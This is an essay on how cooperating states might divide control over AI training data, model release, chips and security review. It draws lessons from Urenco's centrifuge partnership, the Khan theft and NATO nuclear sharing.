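# Dividing control of AI data, model release and hardware among cooperating states

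## The powers being divided, and why states would divide them

Control over an advanced AI system means the power to decide what goes into it, which machines it runs on and who may use it. When several states build, host or oversee such a system together, they can divide these decisions among themselves. One government might let a model be trained on its hospitals' records, using a second country's chips in a third country's data centre, and keep a say over what happens to the model. States have split control of valuable or dangerous technology before, in uranium enrichment, nuclear weapons and satellite navigation. They have divided control of AI only piecemeal, and as of December 2026 no treaty divides all of these powers. There are instead national laws, political declarations, working practices and proposals.

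Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Anyone who has the weights and enough AI chips (processors built for training and running large models) can run the model. This makes the weights worth stealing, and it is why disputes about controlling software often become disputes about buildings, cables and guards.

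### Six powers

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early list of functions that international bodies might perform in governing AI, and noted that states could split them among institutions in several ways. The functions included monitoring compliance, through evaluations and licences, and controlling inputs such as models, computing power and data. Dividing these functions further, into six powers, makes it easier to see who holds which power in a particular case.

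Data use is the power to decide which data may train or test a model, for what purpose, and where the copies may be kept. *Sovereign AI* (2025) sets the demanding standard of exclusive domestic control over data collection, storage and use. Evaluation is testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, before or after release. Release is making the model available to users. A developer can offer hosted access, where users send requests to a model running on someone else's machines, or it can hand over the weights. The choice matters because an operator can switch off hosted access, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Hosted access through a programming interface was the most common route in 2025, used for 45 of that year's 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

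The power over chips covers who may buy, install and use them. Computing power is easy to measure and withhold, and few firms supply it, so *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats it as a source of leverage for both states and companies. Interconnect is the set of links that lets many AI chips work as one machine, inside a data centre or between sites. Whoever controls these links decides whether two countries' data centres can train one model together. Security review is the check that people, sites, suppliers and systems must pass before they get access or begin operating.

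### One model, three states

Suppose three invented states, Aster, Brenn and Corvia, agree to train a model that is good at medicine and useful for many other tasks. Aster has decades of patient records. Brenn's firms make chips that nobody else can match. Corvia has cheap electricity and a large data centre, and Aster has a smaller one.

Aster's health ministry first decides whether the records may be used to train the model. If it refuses, the others can carry on with different data and accept a model that is worse at medicine. It can also agree on condition that the records stay in Aster. Federated learning makes this possible because each site trains the model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) cites Franco-British work of this kind as a way to pool computing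 while each centre keeps full control of its datasets.

Corvia now orders fifty thousand chips, and Brenn's trade ministry must license the export. The ministry can refuse, or it can approve the export on the condition that Corvia doesn't rent the chips to outsiders. Before anyone switches the chips on, a joint security office inspects the site, vets the engineers and investigates the firms that supplied the network equipment. If the site fails these checks, work stops, regardless of who paid for it. The model needs more chips than Corvia has, so the engineers want a link to Aster's data centre. Each government must approve its own end of the link and can disconnect it later.

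After four months of training, the weights are stored in Corvia. Brenn's evaluation institute tests whether the model would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a pathogen. The institute has a veto at this stage if the agreement forbids release without a satisfactory result, but if the agreement requires only a report, the other two states can go ahead despite damning findings. Release itself needs the consent of all three governments. Corvia wants to sell hosted access worldwide, Brenn would accept users in the three member states, and Aster objects to anything beyond medicine. Any of them can lawfully keep the model from the public, but because the weights are in Corvia, its army could start running the model without the other two ever finding out.

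### Authority, custody and ability

In this story, Corvia has everything it needs to use the model alone except the right to do so. Its situation shows the difference between three things that the word "control" can mean. Legal authority is the right, under a law or a contract, to decide how people use a thing. Custody is physical possession of it. Technical ability is the practical means to make something happen or prevent it, such as keys, trained staff and a working switch.

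Different parties held these powers in a real case in June 2026. The US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. The department had authority over release but did not have custody of the models. The company could turn the models off, but not quickly for foreigners alone, and this limit did more to determine who lost access than the order's wording did. Allied governments that had been using the models had none of the three kinds of control.

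Chips show the same separation. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so the firm that trains a model is often not the firm that possesses the hardware. A supplier state (one whose firms make inputs that others cannot easily replace) can also keep some authority over chips long after they have left its territory. Under a US rule of 16 November 2026, described in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, suppliers need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a small cluster's worth of computing. Data centres already renting to such companies have ninety days to get licences. The United States can put pressure on these data centres by threatening future export restrictions, even though it does not possess them.

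It is harder to let a state hold a model without giving it full control of that model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices on which one state could run another's model as a black box, getting answers while the developer's safeguards stay in place.

*Who Can Change Course?* (2026) borrows a distinction between control and legitimate authority to raise the question of whether the people affected accept a holder's decisions as rightful. A state could have all three kinds of control without that acceptance.

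### Reasons for dividing control, and the price

The main motive is fear of someone else's monopoly. Abecassis and colleagues argue that mid-sized economies must either rely on American or Chinese models, which exposes them to data theft, cut-offs and worse terms of trade, or abstain and fall behind economically and militarily. They add that members of a joint project, having different interests, would find it hard to sustain a policy of blanket withholding. This claim about incentives is plausible but untested, because no multinational frontier project exists.

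Dividing control also lets each state contribute what it already has. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) advise governments to find a chokepoint in the supply chain, since a state that holds something the leaders need is harder to cut off. When the United States and several partners signed a political declaration on AI supply chains in November 2026, the State Department likewise said that no nation could secure them alone, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). Some claims overstate what the partners could contribute. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as having ties outside the United States and China, but that includes people from other countries who now work in the United States or China.

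A third reason to divide control is that each state can keep its methods secret. Leading developers protect their methods mainly as trade secrets, and would lose that protection if they explained the methods to partners. If Brenn supplies finished chips and Aster trains on its own records at home, neither has to show the other how its part works.

Dividing control also risks delay, deadlock and exposure. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out the case for a US-led allied project but concedes that it would be more bureaucratic than market development. Delay is unusually harmful in this field because world AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, a data centre held up for a year by approvals opens with less than a third of the share of world capacity its planners intended.

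Storing a model's weights at more sites increases the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one copy and each site has its own staff, suppliers and network. Abecassis and colleagues warn that a foreign owner of rented computers could tamper with a model or cut off access. They have outsiders in mind, but the warning also applies within a partnership, where each member's data centre is foreign to the others. Sharing authority is safer in this respect than sharing custody, because three governments can vote on what happens to a single copy stored at one site.

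A more basic objection is that governments may be dividing powers they do not have. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) points out that private firms decide what to build, how fast, with which safeguards and when to release it. When that essay appeared, the US government's pre-release scrutiny of frontier models was voluntary. A treaty that gives a state control over model release achieves little unless that state's law binds the developer. The June order suggests that US export law can do so, at least for foreign users.

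### Separate decisions and joint decisions

Aster alone decided about its records and Brenn alone decided about its chips, so these were separate decisions. Release was a joint decision, which required every holder to agree to the same act. A refusal in either kind of decision can stop a project. When decisions are separate, the other holders can often work around a refusal by using different data or weaker chips, but they cannot work around a refusal in a joint decision because the act requires everyone's consent. Threshold rules, which require at least k of n parties to agree to an act, fall between the two.

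Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997), in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, found that separating executive from legislature within a country helps prevent abuse of power only with checks and balances, meaning that the two bodies have conflicting interests and must both agree on policy. That result depends on voters, and partner states have no common electorate, so it applies to them only in part. The need for joint agreement does still apply. If Corvia alone decided on release, Aster's power over its records would offer no protection once training had finished. Separate decisions protect each state's own assets, but restraining what the group does with the finished model requires joint decisions.

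In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, a study of West German federalism and the European Community, Scharpf (1988) argues that the effect of requiring unanimity depends on what happens by default when the parties fail to agree. If they have no common policy yet, each remains free to act alone. Once they have one, it continues until everyone agrees to change it, so a single satisfied member can preserve it against all the rest. Under the Community's farm price supports, for example, subsidies rose from about 6 billion units of the Community's currency in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984 and surpluses piled up, but reform still needed every member's consent. Members that fail to agree may also have given up the power to act alone. A credible threat to leave can break the deadlock, and Charles de Gaulle and Margaret Thatcher both won changes that way, but a country with a great deal at stake in the arrangement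 cannot easily make such a threat.

For AI, the default outcome when states disagree matters most at release. If releasing a model requires unanimity, the most cautious state can keep it in the laboratory. But if withdrawing a model also requires unanimity, the least cautious state can keep it in service, even after the partners learn that it helps people break into power grids. Drafters would have to write separate rules for release and withdrawal. The choice between consensus and majority voting is one of the open questions in *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new bodies. Hardware might one day enforce whichever rule states choose. The devices described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* could, in principle, block a large training run until several states had approved it.

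### Where the chips and the developers are

States would enter any such agreement from very unequal positions. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips. That omission may be large, since Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 would amount to roughly a third of China's total.

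Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. Stanford HAI reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main alternative to the American designer Nvidia, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from American institutions in 2025, 30 from Chinese ones and 5 from South Korean ones. "Notable" is a looser category than "frontier". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds frontier developers only in the United States and China, and places France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below the frontier based on estimated computing power. A government with both the developers and most of the chips in its territory needs partners least, and so has the most influence over which decisions will be joint.

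Four questions apply to any arrangement for dividing control, whether it concerns AI or centrifuges. Who holds each power, and do they hold it by law, by possession or by technical means? What enforces the division if a holder cheats, such as a court, an inspector, the threat of losing supplies or a lock in the hardware? Who can block an action, and what happens by default while they do? What happens to the shared assets when a member leaves? If Aster left, it could withdraw its licence to use the patient records, but it would have no simple way to remove from the weights what the model had learned from those records.

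## How three governments share enrichment technology through Urenco

In 1970, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop and sell uranium enrichment through a joint company, Urenco. The company runs the business, while the three governments decide where this dangerous technology may go and who may know how it works.

Enrichment serves both reactors and bombs. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, while a nuclear weapon usually needs about 90%. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall, leaving the gas in the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas only a little, so a plant passes it through a long series of them. An operator can use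 the same machines to keep enriching the uranium until it is suitable for a bomb. Reaching reactor grade takes more than half of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a country with a fuel plant is closer to a bomb than it might seem from the percentages.

### What the company decides and what the governments decide

The Treaty of Almelo, which took force in July 1971, sets the binding rules. Its text is in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). Urenco builds and runs enrichment plants, develops centrifuges and sells its services commercially. Each country has the right to an equal share in the company. A Joint Committee supervises the company. Each government has one representative and one vote on the committee, and every decision must be unanimous.

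The committee decides on any transfer of centrifuge know-how, equipment or enriched uranium to a country outside the three. It also approves the sites of major plants and any change in the company's make-up, and it can issue binding directives to the company. According to Urenco's *Governance*, the committee has no role in daily operations, though it meets the company's executives periodically.

The unanimity rule does less harm here than it did to Europe's farm policy, because the technology stays where it is if the committee cannot agree on an export. Once the committee has approved a transfer, however, stopping it would presumably also need all three votes.

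The governments also gave up some freedom to act alone. None of them may exploit centrifuges commercially outside the partnership, and a government that wants to start new commercial research must first offer it to the company, which has four months to accept. In return, each government gets some protection against losing its supply of enrichment. The company must fill orders from customers in any of the three countries, even if it has to build new capacity, as long as the customer's country provides any finance that the others will not.

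A government that receives classified material from a partner cannot lower the material's secrecy grade without that partner's consent. The committee directs how to grade material that comes out of the joint work. Each government names a national agency to apply the rules on its own territory, to at least a common minimum standard.

International inspectors have a narrower job. The governments promised that the company would not produce weapons-grade uranium for bombs, and that they would not help any state without nuclear weapons, including West Germany and the Netherlands, to get them. To verify this, they accepted the inspection system of Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community), Britain's own accounting measures, and any safeguards each had agreed with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors under such systems check how much uranium enters and leaves a plant and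 how far the operator has enriched it, but not whether someone has copied the drawings.

If the partners disagree about what the treaty means, they try to settle the matter in the committee and then between governments. After that, any of them can ask for binding arbitration, unless another objects on security grounds. Since 1981 a member has been able to leave with a year's notice, but the rules on secrecy, peaceful use and inspection continue to bind it until the partners agree on replacements. This is sensible because a departing government's engineers would still know how to build centrifuges even if it returned the documents.

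### Running centrifuges without learning to build them

Urenco later wanted a plant in the United States, which meant sending secret technology to a country outside the partnership. In 1992 the three governments and the United States signed a treaty to allow this, published in the Dutch treaty series (Tractatenblad) as *vestiging, bouw en exploitatie van een installatie voor de verrijking van uranium* (1992). Under the treaty, classified information goes first to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which must protect it at least as well as the Europeans do and cannot lower its classification without their consent. The United States may pass the technology on only to the other parties. These duties continue after the treaty ends, for as long as the technology remains under American control.

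The United States also had secrets to protect, because US law treats some of the data generated at the plant as restricted. It did not want Urenco to learn anything new from this data. Urenco therefore uses its experience in Europe to write a guide to the classified data it expects the plant to produce. A reviewer approved by the commission checks data against the guide, as far as practicable, before it goes to Urenco, and the commission's staff later audit what was sent. If Urenco has received anything new, the governments and the company consult immediately.

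France joined on similar terms. The French company Areva wanted centrifuges to replace an older kind of enrichment plant, so Urenco moved its centrifuge design and manufacturing into a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), and Areva took half of it. The Treaty of Cardiff (UK government, *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology*, 2007) put ETC under a committee of four governments, which must again decide unanimously. The governments must ensure that owning shares does not give shareholders access to classified information. They also agreed that the treaty would not hinder Urenco's and Areva's right to as many centrifuges as they certify they need.

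The two host countries accepted different inspection terms. France committed to keeping any plant using these centrifuges under IAEA inspection. The United States agreed only to put its plant on a list from which the agency may choose plants to inspect, and to use its "best endeavors" to secure inspections like those in Europe. A further treaty, published by the UK government as *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations* (2012), extended similar terms to any later American plants that use ETC's machines.

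Under these treaties a host can run centrifuges without learning how to build them. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, describe the plants as black boxes because even their operators have no access to the technology inside. In practice, though, ETC has shared some classified design information with nuclear regulators who need to know that a plant is safe, and with the people who assemble the centrifuges. For the New Mexico plant, which opened in 2010, a small number of people at the regulator and at Urenco's American subsidiary received this information.

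The black box arrangement depends on law and guards, since the host has custody of the machines and could in principle open one. France and the United States are also easy tests of the arrangement, because both already had nuclear weapons and their own enrichment industries and so had little to gain from looking inside. A host with no other way to get the technology would be more tempted.

### The Khan theft

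The partnership's worst failure came from inside a member state. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, a Dutch subcontractor, in May 1972 and visited the Almelo enrichment plant within a week, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). According to *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, Khan's clearance did not cover secret documents about the project, but he received them because of a misunderstanding. He spent 16 days translating details of the German centrifuge and took documents home to work on. The summary also reports that witnesses saw him in the production area with a writing pad and that he asked staff to photograph centrifuge drawings for him.

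The partners were supposed to approve any access by a national of a fourth country, but a security officer never told the Joint Committee about Khan and later had to retire for it. When concerns surfaced in 1975, Khan lost his place on the centrifuge project, and he left for Pakistan the same year. From there he kept asking Urenco's staff and contractors for information, while Pakistan bought 6,200 steel tubes and electrical inverters, probably for centrifuges. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* reports that Libya later ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges based on a second-generation Urenco design.

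The partners quarrelled over how much the Dutch had known and when. In a Commons debate in December 1979, the British MP Tam Dalyell charged that people in senior Dutch posts had known of a breach for four years without telling Britain or West Germany (Hansard, 1979). He argued that if they had spoken up, Britain might have understood sooner why Pakistan wanted inverters and blocked the sales. The British file supports a milder reading, in which few people saw Pakistan as a nuclear risk in the mid-1970s and nobody grasped the gravity of Khan's actions until 1979. Margaret Thatcher told MPs in January 1980 that a confidential Dutch report had examined this question, but she would not discuss its findings (Hansard, 1980).

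On either reading, Britain and West Germany depended on the Dutch to find the leak and report it. The treaty obliged the Dutch agency to report any reasonable suspicion of a leak without delay, to West Germany if the secret was German and to the Joint Committee if it came from joint work. But only the Netherlands could investigate or prosecute a leak on its own soil. Dutch officials had found that Khan obtained parts of an advanced design called 4M, but the version of their report given to the Dutch parliament left this out, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch website on the history of nuclear power. Journalists published the full report in 2005. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence, and an appeal court later overturned the verdict.

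The immediate reforms were modest. In September 1979 the Joint Committee concluded that its security rules were adequate in principle, the energy secretary David Howell told Parliament (Hansard, 1979). It decided to monitor more closely whether the three countries were applying them, and to require regular reports from each country's security authorities. This diagnosis was reasonable, since Khan got in because people did not follow the rules.

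In 2005, the Treaty of Cardiff added two restrictions on access to information that are not in Almelo's security annex. Only people who need the information for their work can see it, and nationals of other countries can see material graded confidential or above only if all four governments agree. An agency that suspects a leak must now tell all its counterparts, investigate, and report what it has done to prevent a repeat. The state where the leak took place is still responsible for prosecution.

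### The attempted sale of 2013

In 2013 Britain hoped to sell its third of Urenco to reduce the national debt. The German utilities E.ON and RWE, which owned another third, had wanted to sell for over a decade, and Germany's decision to give up nuclear power led them to decide on a sale. The Dutch government had preferred to keep its third for security reasons, but agreed in May to sell if the conditions were right. Some estimates valued the company at around $15 billion.

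Hibbs and Rengifo argued that a sale was unlikely to spread the technology, because the governments, not the shareholders, protect the secrets. Any change of ownership also needed the Joint Committee's unanimous consent. The Dutch nevertheless wanted the three governments to have rights that would override those of the new owners. These included the rights to approve enrichment contracts, dismiss directors who exposed the company to security risks, veto future share sales and deprive shareholders of their votes. Representatives of the other sellers, and some would-be buyers, replied that nobody would want shares on those terms.

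Their reply exposed a conflict of interest. Britain and the Netherlands were sellers as well as supervisors, and every power they kept as supervisors lowered the price they could expect. No sale followed, and Urenco still lists the same owners. The episode shows that one government could hold up a transaction worth billions. The treaty rules have not been tested against a determined foreign owner.

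### Euratom's title to the material

Under its founding treaty of 1957, Euratom owns the special fissile material in its members' civil programmes, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. But states and companies that have lawfully acquired this material have an unlimited right to use and consume it, provided they follow the inspection and supply rules. The system does not cover material for defence. If a company breaks the inspection rules, the European Commission can place it under outside management for up to four months or take the material away.

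The Community's title makes little difference day to day, because the power company that holds the fuel decides when to burn it and keeps the profit. If something goes wrong, the title gives the Commission a legal basis for reclaiming material that it can locate and weigh. Urenco's governments divided up the knowledge of how to make the machines, which is harder to reclaim.

A joint AI project could copy Euratom's formula, with a common body owning a model's weights and each member having the right to run them. But a reactor uses up its fuel and inspectors can count what remains, whereas running a model doesn't use up its weights, and a copy works as well as the original. A member that held the file could therefore ignore the owner's rights without anything going missing. To prevent this, the common body would need to hold the weights as well as own them, and members would use the model through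 hosted access.

### Weights, chips and the critics of the analogy

Model weights are more like Khan's drawings than like uranium, but their theft would be worse in one respect. Pakistan needed years of building and thousands of imported parts to turn the drawings into enriched uranium, which gave suppliers time to notice and refuse to sell. A thief with model weights needs only enough chips, which may already be running in a data centre.

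Chips resemble centrifuges more closely, because both are machines that few firms can make but that a host can install and run without learning how to manufacture them. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them treat computing hardware as the input that governments could control, much as they control fissile material. In one of these works, Sastry and colleagues concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they emit no radiation, and that releasing trained weights could undermine controls on hardware.

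Inspectors at an enrichment plant can also detect misuse directly by sampling the gas and comparing its enrichment with the level the operator declared. They have no comparable way to measure whether a data centre is training a medical model or one that can break into power grids, since the same chips can train both. An AI version of the peaceful-use commitment in the Treaty of Almelo would need some other test, perhaps of the finished model.

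Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject nuclear models for AI more generally. They argue that AI has uses across the whole economy, while the most important use of nuclear technology is in weapons. They add that even one crude bomb transforms a state's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality, though they allow that superintelligence might change this. Their most serious objection is that an export cartel works only if its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere, and they think AI has no such input. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them to China, Chinese firms may in time catch up, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. They would prefer to build on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation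 Organization.

Hatz replies that most uses of the analogy do not require the two technologies to be alike. Nuclear history provides concepts for describing strategic rivalry and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Its failures also offer lessons, and differences between the technologies can add to them. This is a good defence of studying nuclear cases, but it does not show that an institution built for centrifuges would work for AI.

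The critics' arguments count heavily against a worldwide system for keeping AI from spreading, including proposals for an AI agency modeled on those for atomic energy, because such a system fails if outsiders can get the technology elsewhere. They count less against a partnership like Urenco, whose members only have to protect what they share from one another's mistakes and agree on who else may have it. Members could benefit from doing so even while rivals built their own models, but their vetoes would lose their value as soon as outsiders could get something nearly as good elsewhere.

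The time it takes to bring a treaty into force is another difficulty for anyone copying the arrangement. The Treaty of Washington took effect in February 1995, two and a half years after the governments signed it (Tractatenblad, 1995). At its recent pace, world AI computing capacity would grow about twentyfold in that time.

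## American custody and allied aircraft in NATO nuclear sharing

Several NATO air forces train to drop American nuclear bombs that they cannot unlock, much as Urenco's American and French hosts run machines whose workings they are not supposed to know. The United States keeps 100 to 120 B61 gravity bombs in Europe, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear arsenals. They are at six or seven bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey and possibly Britain. In a war, allied pilots would drop some of them, but only after the American president had released them.

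### Who holds what

The bombs sit in vaults under the floors of aircraft shelters. *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023) reports that where an ally would fly the mission, a US Air Force squadron at the host's base guards and maintains the bombs and would hand them over on orders from Washington. The United States also holds the codes that unlock them. The host provides the base and, in four countries, the aircraft and crews. *FT article on expanding NATO nuclear sharing* (Alberque, 2026) lists the aircraft as Belgian F-16s, German and Italian Tornados and Dutch F-35As.

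At Aviano in Italy, American crews rather than allied ones would fly the mission, in American aircraft. Turkey hosts bombs at Incirlik but doesn't let the United States permanently base aircraft there to carry them, so the aircraft would have to fly in during a crisis. In 2023, Kristensen and colleagues estimated that Aviano and Incirlik each held 20 to 30 bombs, and that the four bases with allied aircraft each held 10 to 15. On those figures, allied crews would carry only about half of the bombs.

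The United States has separate agreements with each host on the exchange of nuclear information, on the storage, custody and release of the bombs, and on the detailed procedures of the two countries' forces. Most of the texts are secret, but Majnemer's *A Nuclear Veto?* describes several from the Cold War, which differed greatly in how much say they gave hosts. A 1962 agreement required the consent of both governments to use American weapons stored in Italy. Canada obtained a similar promise in 1963, but procedures added in 1965 let the commander of North American air defence bypass the Canadian government in an emergency, such as a Soviet attack. West Germany got only a limited commitment to consult, in 1968. According to *A matter of joint decision* (Jones, 2024), Britain agreed consultation procedures with the United States in 1958, and later prime ministers and presidents reaffirmed them.

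### From consultation to the target

An allied aircraft could deliver an American bomb only after several governments had acted.

| Step | Who acts | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Allies discuss and approve the strike | NATO's Nuclear Planning Group | On paper, any member; in practice the United States could go ahead without approval |
| The president authorises the use of the bomb | The United States | The United States |
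| The squadron at the base unlocks the bomb and hands it over | The United States | The United States, by withholding the code or the bomb |
| The crew takes off | The host | The host, by ordering its crew to stand down |
| The aircraft reaches its target | The host's crew, with tankers and other support from allies | The host, by recalling its crew; supporting allies can only make the flight harder |

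The approval in the first row is required by stated policy rather than by treaty. According to a 2022 NATO fact sheet, a mission needs explicit approval from the Nuclear Planning Group and authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. Kristensen and colleagues see no clear reason why a British prime minister would have to authorise the release of American bombs. Majnemer doubts that the group's approval amounts to a veto, because allies without bombs on their soil have few practical ways to stop the United States from using its own weapons. Some of these allies have promised refuelling, reconnaissance and attacks on air defences, but American forces could do this work themselves if the allies withheld their help.

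A host has more leverage because it commands the pilots. But if it refused to fly, the United States could keep the bombs and move them elsewhere or bring in its own aircraft to carry them. To prevent that, the host would have to close its airspace or obstruct American troops on its territory, and nobody knows whether a host would dare. Some hosts might want to, since most German and Dutch respondents in a study that Majnemer cites opposed using nuclear weapons even in reply to a Russian nuclear strike.

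### Two keys or one lock

Britain once had a physical veto over the use of American nuclear missiles based in England. From August 1958 the United States sent 60 Thor missiles to bases there, where British crews manned the missiles and Americans looked after the warheads, according to Kirtland Air Force Base's *This week in history US and UK declared Thor IRBMs operational*. A British officer held the key that launched the missile and an American officer held the key that armed the warhead. This was a two-out-of-two threshold rule: a nuclear strike required both keys, so either government could prevent one by withholding its own. The American Jupiter missiles in Italy worked in the same way.

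A two-key system protects both sides only if different people hold the keys. *Nervous Allies and Trump* (Betts, 2025) recounts that in 1959 a visiting American congressman found a British officer holding both keys to a Thor missile, and that the US Defense Department was indifferent when it heard. In 1960 congressional investigators found a worse case at an airfield where German aircraft stood on alert with American nuclear weapons already aboard and German pilots in the cockpits. The weapons were officially in American custody, but a single American enlisted man guarded each plane or pair of planes, with unclear or impractical instructions about what to do if the pilots tried to leave.

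Betts explains this laxity by distinguishing positive control, the assurance that one can fire a weapon promptly, from negative control, the ability to prevent someone from firing it. The Eisenhower administration expected any big war to be nuclear from the start, so its commanders cared most about being able to fire. Their arrangements gave West Germany some positive control over American weapons, which weakened America's negative control.

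Under President Kennedy, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buying "permissive links" for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces were to use them. A permissive action link is a coded switch that blocks the weapon's arming circuits. With an early version, two custodians connected a decoder to the weapon by cable and dialled in a four-digit code, of which each knew only part. Newer links take six or twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The locks also guard against terrorists and rogue American troops, but according to Bellovin (2004), the original worry was the allies.

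A two-key system requires both governments to take part in a strike. A permissive action link gives a veto only to the United States, because an ally that has loaded the bomb onto its aircraft still needs the American code, while the United States needs nothing from the ally to unlock it. The ally can still refuse to let its pilots fly, but that power comes from owning the aircraft, and the United States has other aircraft it could use.

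A lock also provides little control if its code is widely known. Kristensen and colleagues report a claim by Bruce Blair, an American nuclear security expert, that for 15 years the code was set to eight zeros and this was an open secret. Blair had served with missiles based in the United States, so his claim may be weak evidence about the bombs in Europe. But it would be consistent with what happened in 1959 and 1960, when forces that prized readiness let safeguards lapse.

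### A jointly owned fleet

The new locks reduced the allies' control just as Soviet missiles were making them doubt that the United States would fight a nuclear war on their behalf. They feared that the United States would abandon them in a war, but also that it would drag them into a nuclear war they didn't want.

The Multilateral Force was supposed to ease both. Eisenhower and General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander in Europe, had hoped to make the alliance a nuclear power in its own right, and in 1960 officials considered placing 300 Polaris missiles under its governing council. Under Kennedy the idea became a fleet owned jointly by the members. Each ship would have had sailors from several nations, making it hard for any one country to seize.

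Joint ownership did not settle who could order the missiles fired. If every member had a veto, the fleet would probably be paralysed in a war. If a majority could decide, the United States would have to give up its veto, which it refused to do. If the United States kept its veto, its allies would be as exposed to abandonment as before. The fleet also could not protect them against being dragged into a war, since the president could still fire all the American weapons outside it. There were also practical objections, as the fleet would have been too small for a full war plan and surface ships are easy targets.

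Betts argues that the plan survived for several years because it let diplomats look serious about sharing control without making a choice that would expose the plan's weaknesses. Governments had let it drop by the mid-1960s. The Soviet Union, then negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the United States, also insisted that West Germany must not get control of nuclear weapons. In 1966 it made clear that it did not object to NATO's consultation and planning, and the United States promised never to give up its veto over its own weapons. The two countries wrote the treaty's main articles to fit these positions.

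### Consultation in place of control

The allies instead got a committee, the Nuclear Planning Group, which was founded in 1966 and includes every member of NATO except France, which chose to stay out. It discusses policy, planning, exercises and where to put the weapons. Allied governments can therefore influence plans long before a crisis, but they have little power during one. In 1962 the United States had promised to consult its allies, if time permitted, before using nuclear weapons. NATO later agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the countries that would supply the warheads, the aircraft or the territory, but this was not a formal veto.

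The official language is still vague. On its nuclear policy page, updated in May 2026, NATO says both that the United States has "absolute control and custody" of its bombs in Europe and that allies keep political control of all aspects of NATO's deterrent at all times. Both statements can be true only if political control means something less than the power to decide on a strike. Majnemer sees a reason for the vagueness. Each additional veto makes an enemy less likely to believe that NATO would use the bombs, but with fewer vetoes the United States is more likely to use them against an ally's wishes.

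Since the 1960s, the non-nuclear members have rarely complained about their lack of control. Betts attributes this mostly to their confidence in the United States, whose troop presence in Europe seemed permanent, and he concludes that sharing has been largely symbolic. He is right about the power to fire the weapons, but he undervalues a host country's power to stay out of a strike, which matters to a government whose voters oppose nuclear weapons.

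### Relying on the United States since 2025

That confidence has weakened. Majnemer argues that allies that host American bombs must trust the United States to respect their vital interests, keep its agreements and look after the weapons competently. President Trump's second administration has given them reason to doubt all three, for example by threatening the sovereignty of Canada and Greenland and by firing and then rehiring staff at the agency that oversees the American nuclear stockpile. Lawfare reports that American officials have said their nuclear commitments to NATO will not change.

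European governments have responded by drawing closer to the United States while also looking for a second protector. In March 2025 Friedrich Merz, soon to be German chancellor, said he wanted to discuss nuclear sharing with France and Britain. That July, France and Britain declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, which remain independent (Kristensen and Korda 2026, *World nuclear forces*). In March 2026 President Macron offered allies joint exercises and a part in French nuclear strategy, and Poland was the first to join, according to Népszava's *Bombák földje lehet Európa*. But Macron has insisted that only the French president will decide whether to use French weapons, so an ally that turned to France would still depend on another country's leader.

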